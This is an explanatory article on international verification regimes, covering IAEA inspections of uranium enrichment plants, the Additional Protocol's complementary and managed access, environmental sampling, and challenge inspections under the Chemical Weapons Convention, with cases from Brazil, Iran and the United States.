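The proposal also had an advantage for the operator. Plants must hold cylinders long enough for inspectors to have a chance to check them, which can delay deliveries. The holding period under the existing system was about 30 days. It would be 32 days with 6 random inspections a year, but only 14 days with 14 inspections.

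### Larger plants and remote monitoring

The range of 4 to 12 hall visits a year was meant for plants with a capacity of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, and some later plants are several times larger. Making a significant quantity of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes roughly 5 tonnes of separative work. If an operator devoted a tenth of a 500-tonne plant to this, it would need about 37 days, and there would be a 72 percent chance that at least one of 12 random visits a year fell within that period. A tenth of a 9,000-tonne plant could do the same work in about two days, which would reduce the chance to 6 percent. These figures leave out the time needed to alter the cascades, which would give inspectors more time at both plants.

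In *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues*, Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010) also found that unannounced inspections could detect the production of highly enriched uranium only if an operator needed about 20 to 30 days to make a significant quantity. Production is likely to take that long only in small plants.

The same study calculated that, with a measurement uncertainty of 0.2 percent, the standard error of the material balance would be 0.18 significant quantities at a 500-tonne plant and 3.2 at a 9,000-tonne plant. To keep a 50 percent chance of detecting a diversion, the IAEA would have to increase its laboratory samples from 20 to 356 a year.

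The paper therefore favoured instruments that run without an inspector. Load cells, the scales at the feed and withdrawal stations, record a cylinder's changing weight as it empties or fills. Monitors on the pipes that carry gas to and from the cascades measure its enrichment. With pipe monitors and the operator's own scales combined, the large plant would need 58 laboratory samples a year instead of 356. The number would fall to 11 if the IAEA accepted a 10 percent chance of catching small errors in individual cylinders, because the instruments would observe all the material anyway. Inspectors could take these samples and check the instruments for tampering during 4 to 7 unannounced visits.

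Continuous weights show the flow through the plant and therefore how well it performs, which makes them useful to inspectors and sensitive for operators. One suggested solution was to send IAEA headquarters in Vienna only a coloured status light each day: green for normal, then yellow, orange and red as more data went missing. The detailed data would follow less often. Boyer and colleagues pointed out that a light would not give inspectors the data they needed to confirm that the instruments had worked properly. Infrequent reporting also allows more cylinders to pass unchecked after a breakdown. At the largest plant, one complete failure could let 96 cylinders through if the system reported weekly, and 173 feed cylinders alone if it reported monthly.

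The IAEA has adopted parts of these proposals, but remote instruments have supplemented inspectors' visits rather than replaced them. According to Durst and colleagues, by 2009 the agency inspected enrichment plants either monthly on a schedule or at random and short notice 3 to 6 times a year. Checking the annual inventory at a large plant could take ten inspectors five working days. Use of permanent enrichment monitors was limited. The agency's 2019 guide still describes monthly inspections, random unannounced ones several times a year, or both. It lists the mailbox and random inspections among the measures available to the IAEA, and load cells as one way to weigh cylinders during the annual inventory.

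### Brazil's screens at Resende

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to start a centrifuge plant at Resende with machines its navy had designed. When IAEA inspectors came in April, Brazil did not let them see many of the centrifuge components, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection* (2004).

Brazil said it was protecting a new centrifuge design from competitors. *Brazil as Litmus Test*, a 2005 article by Squassoni and Fite, explains that the centrifuges used two magnetic bearings instead of one, which Brazil regarded as a significant commercial advantage. Brazil reportedly worried that two hours would be too short to cover the sensitive parts before each visit, a problem that permanent screens would solve. According to the press report *Brazil Shielding Uranium Facility*, a Brazilian official argued that the IAEA could still test the area around the machines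 and the uranium entering and leaving them.

The IAEA wanted to see more of the centrifuges to make sure nobody was diverting material to a weapons programme. It was already inspecting ten other centrifuge plants, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), and could cite that practice as precedent. Brazil's covert nuclear weapons programme, which it began in 1975 and abandoned in the late 1980s, added to the concern.

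Some critics did not believe that the screens protected a trade secret. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argued that Brazil was more likely hiding where the design came from. It cited evidence that a former employee of a German centrifuge company and other experts had helped Brazil. In 1996 Brazil had arrested the former employee, whom Germany wanted to prosecute for selling blueprints to Iraq. Brazil's science minister insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian. Other critics said that the European enrichment company Urenco had tried two magnetic bearings and dropped them as inefficient.

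Outsiders could not settle this argument because the screens hid the evidence. A stolen design would have mattered to Urenco and to governments trying to stop the trade in centrifuge technology, but it would not have shown whether Brazil was diverting uranium, which is what the IAEA had to establish.

The dispute delayed the start of the plant, which gave Brazil a reason to compromise. In October it proposed to make parts of the centrifuges visible and screen off the rest (Los Angeles Times, 2004). Inspectors who visited that month saw pipes, valves, connections and sampling points. They returned in November to verify the plant's design. On 25 November the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle that would allow "credible inspections" while protecting Brazil's commercial interests (IAEA transcript, 2004).

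Brazil could apparently keep the bearings covered in the first module, a group of four cascades, but had to redesign the casings for later modules. Presumably the new casings would hide the bearings without a separate cover, so inspectors could see everything around them. In return, the inspection plan included extra containment and surveillance measures where gas entered and left the cascades.

The settlement gave inspectors most of the access they needed to detect highly enriched uranium. They could look for new connections and check the uranium going in and out. They could not examine the machines closely enough to judge how much each could enrich, which might have helped Brazil understate the plant's capacity and use the excess to enrich undeclared feed. But Squassoni and Fite note that critics faulted the 1983 approach in general because the IAEA did not verify the capacity of individual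 centrifuges. Closer surveillance of the feed and withdrawal points was also a more direct way to detect undeclared feed than viewing the bearings.

The IAEA later considered its access sufficient, according to an AFP report in the Mail & Guardian. Brazil inaugurated the plant in May 2006 and completed its first phase, with ten cascades, in late 2022. The IAEA shares inspections there with ABACC, the agency through which Brazil and Argentina check each other's nuclear material. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records that their joint inspections in the two countries included unannounced visits and short-notice random ones. In December 2025 six inspectors from each agency attended a course, held partly at Resende, on procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants.

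## Short-notice access under the IAEA's Additional Protocol

The arrangements for centrifuge halls apply inside plants that a state has declared. To find an undeclared plant, inspectors may need to enter the building next to a reactor, a workshop that makes machine parts, or a warehouse with no known link to nuclear work. The Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's Board approved in May 1997, gives inspectors the right to make these visits, which the agency calls complementary access. A non-nuclear-weapon state that concludes a protocol must accept every measure in the model.

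### A wider declaration

The protocol, as reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), extends a state's declaration to work that it could do before it had any nuclear material to report. The state must describe:

- government-funded or government-controlled research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material
- every building on a nuclear site, with its use, a map and, where the use does not make them obvious, the contents
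- factories that make certain equipment, such as centrifuge components, and the scale of their operations
- uranium mines, and large stocks of uranium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment
- exports of specialised nuclear equipment
- its plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years

The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, with updates by 15 May each year and export reports every quarter. The state only has to make "every reasonable effort" to report private research on enrichment or reprocessing, since a government may not know what every company is doing.

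A dishonest state can leave things out of this declaration too, but the omissions are harder to keep consistent with what other states report. Suppose one country reports exporting frequency changers, which control centrifuge motors, to a company in another. The IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm the sale, and the state has 60 days to answer. If that state has declared no enrichment work, the agency has an inconsistency to resolve and a reason to ask for a visit.

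### Where inspectors may go, and how soon

What inspectors may do depends on the kind of place.

| Place | Reason for the visit | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site | To check selectively for undeclared material and activities | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, apply seals | No substitute allowed |
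| Mines, and declared places with impure uranium, exempted material or certain wastes | The same | Look around, count and measure material, take samples, examine records | No substitute allowed |
| Closed-down nuclear facilities | To confirm that they are out of use | The same as on a nuclear site | No substitute allowed |
| Other declared places, such as a centrifuge parts factory | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Look around, take environmental samples, use detectors, examine production and shipping records | The state must try to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
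| Anywhere else the IAEA names | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples; look around and use detectors if the results do not settle the matter | The state must try to offer a nearby place or other means |

Inspectors' rights are weakest at places the state has not declared, although an undeclared plant would be in one of them. Oddly, the protocol allows visual observation there only if environmental samples have been taken first and the results leave the question open, but inspectors can hardly avoid seeing the place while they take the samples.

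The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and the activities it plans. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site for an inspection or a visit to verify design information, they can ask to enter any other place on that site with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Before requesting access over an inconsistency, the agency must give the state a chance to explain, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. In practice, the state can therefore have much longer warning, because it can infer from the agency's questions which building interests the inspectors.

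Two administrative rules keep approvals and visas from delaying short-notice visits. Under the older safeguards agreements, a government had to accept an inspector before he or she could work in the country. Under the protocol, a government that does not object within three months is treated as having accepted the inspector. It must also issue visas valid for several entries over at least a year, so the IAEA does not have to apply for one after choosing a place to visit.

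If a state refuses access, the director general can call for a special inspection, as Kerr and Nikitin (2017) explained to the US Congress in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. This is the same slow procedure that North Korea resisted in 1993.

### How often the IAEA uses this access

The protocol forbids the agency from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and complementary access is rare compared with inspections. The agency carried out 140 complementary accesses in 2017 and 183 in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. The 2018 figure was about 6 percent of its 3,011 field verifications. Kerr and Nikitin counted 129 protocols in force in October 2017, so states averaged about one visit each that year.

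For each state, the agency's analysts identify the possible routes to weapon material and estimate whether each would take two years or less, two to five years, or longer. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes complementary access as a particularly important way to look for undeclared steps on these routes. The agency focuses its visits on short routes and sensitive processes such as enrichment.

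Of the 144 states with protocols in force in June 2025, 138 had comprehensive safeguards agreements. The number with both was still 138 for all of 2025, according to a report on the agency's annual statement by the Egyptian news site El Balad, *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of those states, the same number as the year before. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025, which include inspections and complementary access.

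### Article 7, clause by clause

Managed access under the protocol begins when the host state requests it. The agency must then make arrangements with the state, so inspectors cannot insist on an unrestricted view. The request must serve one of the three purposes in Article 7. A host might cover a centrifuge rotor to prevent the spread of weapons knowledge. It might also keep inspectors away from the alarm system around a plutonium store to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or hide the recipe for a fuel coating to protect commercial information.

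Military secrecy is not one of the three purposes for which a state may manage access, even though, as Kerr and Nikitin note, the IAEA can visit military sites under both the protocol and the safeguards agreement. A state that wants to hide a radar console must justify doing so under one of those purposes or reach an understanding with the agency. It can also cite the protocol's preamble, which requires the agency to take account of "other security provisions in force".

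The article requires that the IAEA still be able to give credible assurance "at the location in question", so the host cannot close one building to inspectors and argue that the rest of the country looks clean.

How much a cover hinders inspectors depends on what they are trying to find out. If they want to know whether someone has handled uranium in a room, they can take samples and readings around a covered machine. If they want to know whether a workshop makes centrifuge rotors, they may need to see the shape of the part on the lathe, and covering it would defeat the purpose of the visit. The host might let an inspector measure the covered part's length and diameter, which could be enough to rule out a rotor. Article 7 does not name anyone to decide whether such an offer is good enough, so the agency draws its own conclusion from the access the host allows.

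A state may tell the IAEA in its declaration where it expects to ask for managed access. An honest state has a reason to do this, because a restriction announced a year before a visit cannot be a reaction to the inspectors' interest in a particular building. But the notice is optional, and a cheating state could list its illicit workshop along with twenty harmless ones. If the list leaked, it would also help outsiders find the country's sensitive sites.

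The final clause covers the period before the two sides agree on detailed procedures. During that time, the state can use managed access and the agency can use its rights of access under another article, so neither side gains much by prolonging the negotiation.

### A visit under the American rules

*Scope and conduct of complementary access*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), describes a visit in more detail than the protocol does. When the IAEA asks the US government for access to a company that has reported making centrifuge parts, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security notifies the company. The company must then identify any technology on its premises that is subject to US arms export controls. Inspectors may not see that technology without the government's permission. A government host team must accompany the inspectors on every visit.

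The company first briefs the inspectors on its safety and security rules. It can add a map, an overview of its work and a proposed route for the visit, but the briefing may not last more than an hour. Without that limit, the company could easily use up the working day with a long presentation.

The host team can remove sensitive papers from offices and cover displays, stores and equipment. After consulting the company, the team's leader agrees with the inspectors on which areas they may see. If these restrictions keep the inspectors from achieving their aims, the team must make every reasonable effort to offer them another way to do so.

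Inspectors may examine the records behind the company's declaration, including production and shipment data. They may not see financial, pricing, personnel or patent data, or research data that the company did not have to report, unless the host team's leader decides they need to. This division is sensible for a parts factory, because the inspectors need to know how many rotors the company made and where it sent them, but seldom what it charged.

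The inspectors can use radiation detectors and communicate freely with IAEA headquarters, but they need the host team's consent to remove or transmit any document, photograph or sample. The bureau will not seek access for environmental sampling until the president has reported to the relevant congressional committees that he has decided to permit it.

The rule does not require a closing discussion, but a guide for host states by the IAEA (2014) includes one, where the two sides can clear up any misunderstanding while the inspectors can still go back and look. Within 60 days of the visit, the agency must tell the US government what it did. If the visit concerned a question or inconsistency, the agency must report the results within 30 days of reaching them. The bureau passes the results to the company as far as practicable.

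### The national security exclusion

The United States can also keep inspectors out altogether, rather than only managing how a visit proceeds. Its protocol, in force since 2009, excludes activities of direct national security significance and the places and information associated with them. Federal agencies decide when to use this exclusion, guided by principles developed for the purpose, according to the State Department's analysis of the agreement, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*.

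The exclusion follows from the country's status as a recognised nuclear-weapon state. Much of the undeclared nuclear material an inspector might find in the United States is there legally. The NPT also forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire nuclear weapons, which is a reason to keep foreign inspectors away from warhead designs. When the IAEA's Board approved the model protocol, it let these states choose which measures to accept, provided that the measures served non-proliferation or made safeguards more efficient.

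The United States said it accepted visits to help the agency develop procedures and techniques for finding undeclared activities in other countries. Accepting them also partly answered the old West German and Japanese complaint that only their companies had to admit inspectors. But the same exclusion would defeat the protocol's purpose in a non-nuclear-weapon state, because the government could apply it to any building the agency suspected. For the same reason, a smooth visit to an American factory is evidence that the procedures are workable, but not that they would expose a host that was cheating.

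### What a swipe can disclose

The IAEA collected 600 environmental samples in 2023. A typical sample is a swipe, a cloth that an inspector has wiped over a bench or ventilation grille. A particle of uranium oxide one micrometre across weighs about 6 trillionths of a gram but contains about 13 billion uranium atoms, enough for a laboratory to measure the proportions of the main isotopes.

Measuring particles one at a time can reveal things that an average would hide. Suppose a cloth from a plant declared to enrich uranium to no more than 5 percent carries 1,000 particles at 4 percent and 10 particles of the same size at 60 percent. The average enrichment is:

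(1,000 × 4 + 10 × 60) ÷ 1,010 ≈ 4.6 percent

The average would raise no questions, but any one of the ten particles would.

Hosts also find it hard to control what swipe sampling reveals, because the cloth picks up whatever is on the surface. Inspectors who only want to know whether a laboratory has handled undeclared uranium may also learn how highly enriched a customer's fuel was. Uranium-236, which is almost absent in nature, would indicate that some of the uranium had been through a reactor. Laboratories in the IAEA's network are also developing ways to determine a particle's age. At a weapons plant, a swipe could reveal the composition of the warhead material.

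Sampling can even reveal another country's secrets. In 2003 inspectors checking Iran's declaration found particles of highly enriched uranium at Iranian centrifuge sites, although Iran said it had not enriched uranium that far. Later analysis largely supported Iran's explanation that most of the particles came from Pakistan's enrichment programme and had arrived on second-hand equipment.

Most of the protocol's limits on sampling concern where and why the agency takes samples. Inspectors can sample a particular location to look for undeclared material or activities there. The Board must approve the method and its procedures before the agency samples air, water or soil across a whole region. The protocol does not limit the laboratory to answering an agreed yes-or-no question, so the host has to rely on how the agency handles a swipe cloth once it has left the site.

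The agency can analyse samples at its own laboratory in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, or send them to its network of 26 qualified laboratories at the European Commission and in 13 countries, including the United States, Russia and China. The IAEA sends samples out under code numbers, so the laboratory does not learn which country they came from. The codes protect the host less well when a sample contains an unusual mixture of isotopes, because an expert may be able to guess its origin.

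### Who may see the results

Even inside the IAEA, the 1965 secrecy rule lets an employee share a commercial secret only with the director general and colleagues the director general has authorised. A small group of specialists evaluates all the information about a given state, because they have to compare sample results with trade data, satellite images and the state's own declarations.

The Additional Protocol requires the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" for protecting confidential information. The regime must include general principles for handling it, conditions in staff contracts, and procedures for breaches and suspected breaches. The Board approves the regime and reviews it periodically. When cameras or instruments transmit data to Vienna, the agency must also take account of the need to protect commercial information and sensitive designs.

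The protocol does not specify penalties for leaking confidential information. The IAEA can discipline or dismiss an employee, but its staff have immunity from legal process for their official acts unless the director general waives it. Dismissing an employee who leaked a valuable design does little to compensate the company that lost it. Even hosts that trust the agency can therefore reasonably cover what inspectors do not need to see.

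### Can a host clean the site first?

A day's notice gives a cheating host time to remove computers, papers and small equipment. When the inspectors arrive, the host can invoke Article 7, which allows managed access, and cover whatever was too heavy to move. Some of this is hard to prevent, but cloth does not stop gamma rays, so a detector beside a covered object may still detect uranium or plutonium unless the host has added heavy shielding. Emptying a building in a hurry can also attract attention, for example in satellite images. The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to Xinhua.

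Particles are harder to remove than equipment. Imagine that illicit work has left a million uranium particles in a room and that cleaners remove 99.9 percent of them, leaving 1,000. If inspectors wipe 1 percent of the surface and their cloths pick up half the particles there, they will collect five on average. The chance that they collect at least one is:

1 − e^(−5) ≈ 99 percent

If the cleaners remove 99.99 percent of the particles, the average number on the cloth falls to half a particle, and the chance of finding at least one falls to 39 percent. These figures assume that the remaining particles are spread evenly across the room and that the laboratory finds every particle on the cloth. A thorough host can therefore evade detection, but ordinary scrubbing may not be enough.

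In January 2020 the IAEA asked Iran for complementary access to two undeclared locations, Varamin and Marivan. Iran refused for about seven months, until after the Board had called on it to cooperate, so the 24-hour rule was of little use. Iran had also demolished most of the buildings at Varamin in 2004. Grossi told the Board in June 2025 that inspectors had nevertheless found man-made uranium particles at both places and at Turquzabad, which they had visited in 2019.

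The particles showed that uranium had been at these places but not what Iran had done with it or where it had gone. The agency questioned Iran about this for years. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran still had no technically credible explanation for undeclared material and activities at three locations, including Varamin and Turquzabad. In June 2025, six years after the visit to Turquzabad, the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement.

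Particle analysis also helps little when the illicit work involves no nuclear material. A workshop that makes centrifuge rotors, or a room where engineers design a warhead on computers, may never contain any uranium. At some sites, the IAEA and the inspected state also dispute who may take the samples, as they did at the Iranian military site of Parchin.

When a host's restrictions leave a question unresolved, the IAEA can decline to draw a conclusion, even for states with almost no nuclear activity. El Balad reported that, as of the end of 2025, the agency had drawn no conclusion for 11 such states because their old agreements gave it too few rights to check. Iran's case is more serious. It stopped applying its protocol in February 2021, according to the IAEA (2025). The agency could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about previously declared material that it had been unable to verify, including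 the stockpile of highly enriched uranium, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

If the IAEA declines to draw a conclusion, a host cannot use managed access to obtain a clean report. This is weaker as a deterrent, because it carries no automatic penalty and many states are already in a similar position. For 63 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol, the agency's conclusion for 2025 covered only declared material. Most of them may be waiting for the agency to finish its evaluation, so a host that quietly obstructs inspectors would not stand out.

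## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The IAEA decides which places it wants to visit under the Additional Protocol, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention a government that suspects a violation can choose the place by requesting a challenge inspection. Article IX (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) allows such a request for any place on another party's territory or under its control, such as a declared chemical plant, an air base or an undeclared warehouse.

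The requesting state must say which rules it thinks the other state has broken and supply the information behind its suspicion. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention, so the requesting state does not need majority support. Stopping an inspection takes 31 of 41 votes, and neither of the two states involved may vote. If the council cannot assemble in time, the inspection goes ahead, according to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the proceedings of a Washington workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries worked through a fictional case.

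### From the request to the gate

Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex sets the deadlines, most of which run from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site also has the text, under the title *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW's director general tells the host which site the team will inspect |
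| 12 hours after arrival | The host begins recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | The host accepts the perimeter that the requesting state has drawn, or proposes another |
| 36 hours after arrival | The host has brought the inspectors to the perimeter |
| 108 hours after arrival | The host gives access inside the requested perimeter |
| 84 hours after access begins | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

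The perimeter is a line on a map, at least 10 metres outside any building. The host may propose a larger perimeter, which must enclose the whole of the original. It might do this to keep inspectors away from sensitive buildings while the two sides negotiate, or to gain more places to hide things. If the two sides have not agreed within 72 hours of the team's arrival at the site, the host's perimeter becomes final. The host must still give access inside the original perimeter by the 108-hour deadline, which allows 36 hours for transport and 72 for negotiation.

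A host that uses all the time allowed therefore has 120 hours, or five days, between learning the location and letting inspectors in. The 84 hours of inspection bring the total to eight and a half days. Declared sites have much shorter deadlines. At a declared chemical weapons store, for example, the host must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours and let it in after a briefing and discussion of no more than three hours. The five-day delay applies to undeclared sites, where a violator would be more likely to work.

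Experts have disagreed about how much this delay matters. In Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), the Kyoto law professor Masahiko Asada cites the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, who argued in 1992 that chemical weapons production is very hard to clean up because modern equipment could find traces in a reaction vessel even after extensive cleaning. If Krepon was right, inspectors' access to the vessel matters more than whether they reach it on the first day or the fifth. But his argument applies to production. A host could remove sealed shells or laboratory notebooks in far less than five days and leave little behind.

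The 84-hour limit also constrains the inspectors. Tucker describes a working day of eight hours' inspection, eight hours' reporting and eight hours' rest, which would leave each inspector about 28 hours for inspecting. The OPCW estimated that a team could realistically collect and analyse no more than about seven samples on site. If inspectors want the results before they leave, they need to take the samples at least 48 hours before the end. They therefore have to decide where to sample within the first 36 hours, before they know the site well.

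### Watching the exits

The annex requires monitoring for evidence leaving the site while the two sides negotiate, but only from 24 hours after the host learns the location. The host must then keep traffic logs, take photographs or make video recordings at the exits, or let inspectors do this. According to Tucker, the OPCW considered monitoring by the host "utterly lacking in credibility", since a guilty host could leave a truck out of the log.

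Inspectors can take over monitoring the exits once they reach the perimeter, which may be 48 hours after the host received notice. They can record traffic and inspect departing vehicles under managed access. If the host will not fully open a truck, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the truck is unrelated to the suspected violation. Inspectors may also work in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter, where they can take wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water. These samples could reveal production before anyone enters a building.

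Inspectors may not search people or their personal cars as they leave the site. During a trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left when the shift changed. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. This made sense if they were looking for tonnes of a chemical agent, but it would not have stopped an employee from taking production records home by car.

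A host that wants to appear cooperative can close most of these gaps by letting a few inspectors go straight to the site's exits while the rest of the team and its equipment are still on the way. The OPCW has no aircraft and normally uses commercial flights, so a large team may arrive in several groups. But the host has no duty to let the first group go ahead, and may keep it at the airport until everyone has arrived.

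### What the host may cover

The host must give access inside the perimeter, but it negotiates with the inspectors over how much they see in each place. At the opening briefing it can point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant. The annex then names seven measures it may take:

- removing sensitive papers from offices
- shrouding sensitive displays, stores and equipment
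- shrouding computers and other electronic systems
- logging off computers and turning off instruments that display data
- restricting the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present
- random selective access, in which inspectors choose a set number or percentage of the buildings, or of the rooms and contents of a sensitive building
- in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site

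In a pilot plant with a new manufacturing process, for example, the rest of the team might wait at the door while one inspector walks through to check that nothing prohibited is there.

A host that limits access must make every reasonable effort to address the concern that prompted the inspection in another way. The inspectors' final report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, and it goes to every party to the Convention. A host that covers half the site and offers no other way to address the concern can therefore expect other governments to learn of it.

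It is less clear who prevails when the two sides disagree about a particular cover. Participants in the 2002 workshop thought that a host could use a managed access technique only with the team's agreement. The annex does make the extent of access negotiable, but it also describes protective measures as the host's right. In practice, the 84-hour limit favours the host, because inspectors may accept a poor substitute rather than spend time arguing about a cover that they need for the rest of the site.

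National constitutions can limit access too. The annex lets the host take account of constitutional rules on property and searches when it gives access. Asada attributes this provision to American insistence. In the United States, the government needs a criminal warrant if the owner of a private site refuses entry, and a separate one for each owner if there are several. Asada questions how well the ban on concealing violations would work in such cases. If a court did refuse a warrant, inspectors could not tell whether the area closed to them concealed a violation.

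### Choosing ten buildings out of fifty

Of the seven measures, random selective access is the easiest to analyse mathematically. Suppose a military depot has 50 similar storage bunkers and the host agrees that inspectors may choose any 10. If one bunker contains chemical shells, the chance that inspectors choose it is 10 in 50, or 20 percent. If three bunkers contain shells, the chance that inspectors find at least one of them is:

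1 − (40/50 × 39/49 × 38/48) ≈ 50 percent

If three of 50 bunkers held prohibited items, inspectors would need to enter 27 at random to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the three. If only one bunker held them, inspectors would need to enter 45, which would leave the host little protection for sensitive information.

The host can also lower the chance of discovery from 50 percent to 20 percent by moving all the shells from three bunkers into one during the five days it may have before the inspectors arrive. Watching the exits does not help, because the shells need not leave the site.

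The formula assumes that inspectors choose bunkers without knowing anything about them. Several participants in the 2002 workshop wanted an "informed" choice instead, in which the team first walks through with the doors open and then picks rooms to inspect in detail. If a quick look showed that 30 of the 50 bunkers could not contain shells, inspectors could choose their 10 from the other 20. They would then have a 50 percent chance of finding the shells if one bunker held them, and an 89 percent chance of finding at least one such bunker if there were three. The host gives up some secrecy, because inspectors glimpse every room during the walk-through.

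Random selection works best when the buildings look alike and serve the same purpose. In the workshop's fictional case, the host offered inspectors access to five of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory, chosen at random, and the team accepted. If one room had been illicit, the inspectors would have had a two-in-three chance of missing it. Some participants thought random selection was unsuitable there because laboratory rooms differ, and finding nothing suspicious in a storeroom gives little reassurance about a synthesis laboratory.

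### From "anywhere, anytime" to managed access

Negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva spent years debating access. In a February 1984 paper, Britain argued that challenge inspections could not replace routine ones but could deal with suspected violations that inspections of declared plants would miss. That April, the American vice president, George Bush, presented a draft treaty with short-notice inspections that states could not refuse at many sites, an approach that became known as "anywhere, anytime". The Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspections in 1987.

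The United States then grew more cautious, because the same rule would let foreign inspectors into its own secret military sites. On 15 July 1991 it proposed a new scheme, co-sponsored by Britain, Japan and Australia, according to the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 1991). The negotiators' compromise, in the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), was that a state could not refuse an inspection but could negotiate what inspectors saw once they were inside.

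The United States also opposed letting OPCW member states rule on whether a violation had occurred. As a result, the Executive Council reviews the inspectors' report and must "address" any concerns about non-compliance. It can recommend measures to the conference of all the parties, but ruling on violations is not part of its stated role.

### Trial inspections

Britain tested the idea during the negotiations. In June 1989 the Foreign Office minister William Waldegrave told Parliament about a programme of trial inspections at military facilities, which he believed was the first in the world (Hansard, 1989). Another minister explained the following year that the aim was to find out whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting legitimate national security interests, particularly at sensitive sites (Hansard, 1990).

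The UK government published its analysis in *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* in July 1990. It later held two practice inspections with Germany and others at civil chemical plants, both listed in the CBW Events catalogue *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*.

John Walker of the British Foreign Office summarised the lessons of the trials at government sites for the 2002 workshop. His main conclusion was that "no building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided", as long as the host prepares carefully and sets limits. He advised hosts to be open wherever they had no security concern, because this made inspectors more willing to believe them elsewhere. But inspectors suspected that hosts who seemed too helpful were steering them. Staff who did not know an answer did better to find it than to guess, because even an honest mistake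 looks like deception when an inspector later finds the right answer.

Walker told inspectors not to rely too heavily on their equipment. They could compare purchase records, production logs and what staff told them, and ask the host to explain any discrepancies. These methods suit managed access because a host can cover a machine much more easily than it can make the invoices, overtime sheets and waste records for a fictitious product agree.

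Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States had also held trials by 2002. OPCW staff took part in some of them, and Britain described its own later exercises as a way to help the organisation prepare (*CWC inspection guide*, 2001). The trials exposed several practical problems:

- In Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75 percent of what they heard.
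- At American military sites, hosts tended to make the opening briefing as uninformative as possible, whereas chemical companies gave some of the best briefings during routine inspections.
- In a British exercise, the person playing the requesting state's observer had secret instructions to gather intelligence. The host confined him to a small room, so he called a press conference and accused the host of hiding essential information.

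The British exercise shows why hosts are wary of observers, who do not have the inspectors' duty of confidentiality. A host may refuse to admit an observer, but the final report will record the refusal.

These trials are better evidence that hosts can protect their secrets than that inspectors can catch a violator. The hosts had volunteered and wanted the exercise to succeed, and the teams had only about ten people. The planners assumed a team of 30 for the workshop's fictional chemical complex of roughly 700 acres. None of the trials had tested whether the OPCW could transport, house and coordinate a team of that size within the deadlines.

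### A right that states have not used

In 1992 some of those involved expected states to request at least three or four challenge inspections a year. By the end of 2002 the OPCW had carried out about 1,300 inspections at declared facilities in 51 countries, according to the OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), but no state had requested a challenge inspection. States had still not used their right to request one two decades after the Convention entered into force.

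The United States, Iran and Cuba have all alleged violations of the Convention without requesting a challenge inspection. At the Convention's first review conference in 2003, the United States said it believed that Iran had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents and had made some nerve agents, and it also named Sudan as a concern. Iran denied the charge and accused the United States of violating the Convention, partly through the American law that implements it. Cuba had accused the United States of breaches at its naval base at Guantánamo Bay.

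Asada gives several reasons for this reluctance. A government that requests an inspection may fail to prove its case. If inspectors find nothing, the public may conclude that the accused state is innocent, even though the inspectors may have gone to the wrong building or arrived too late. The requesting government would then find it harder to justify sanctions or other measures of its own. It may therefore prefer to leave the suspicion unresolved.

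A guilty host could also block the inspection. Participants in the 2002 workshop expected that a violator would almost certainly not let inspectors into a building full of chemical shells, because refusing to cooperate would do it less political damage than being caught. They thought inspectors could realistically hope to find suspicious inconsistencies rather than proof, and advised a requesting state to say so from the start.

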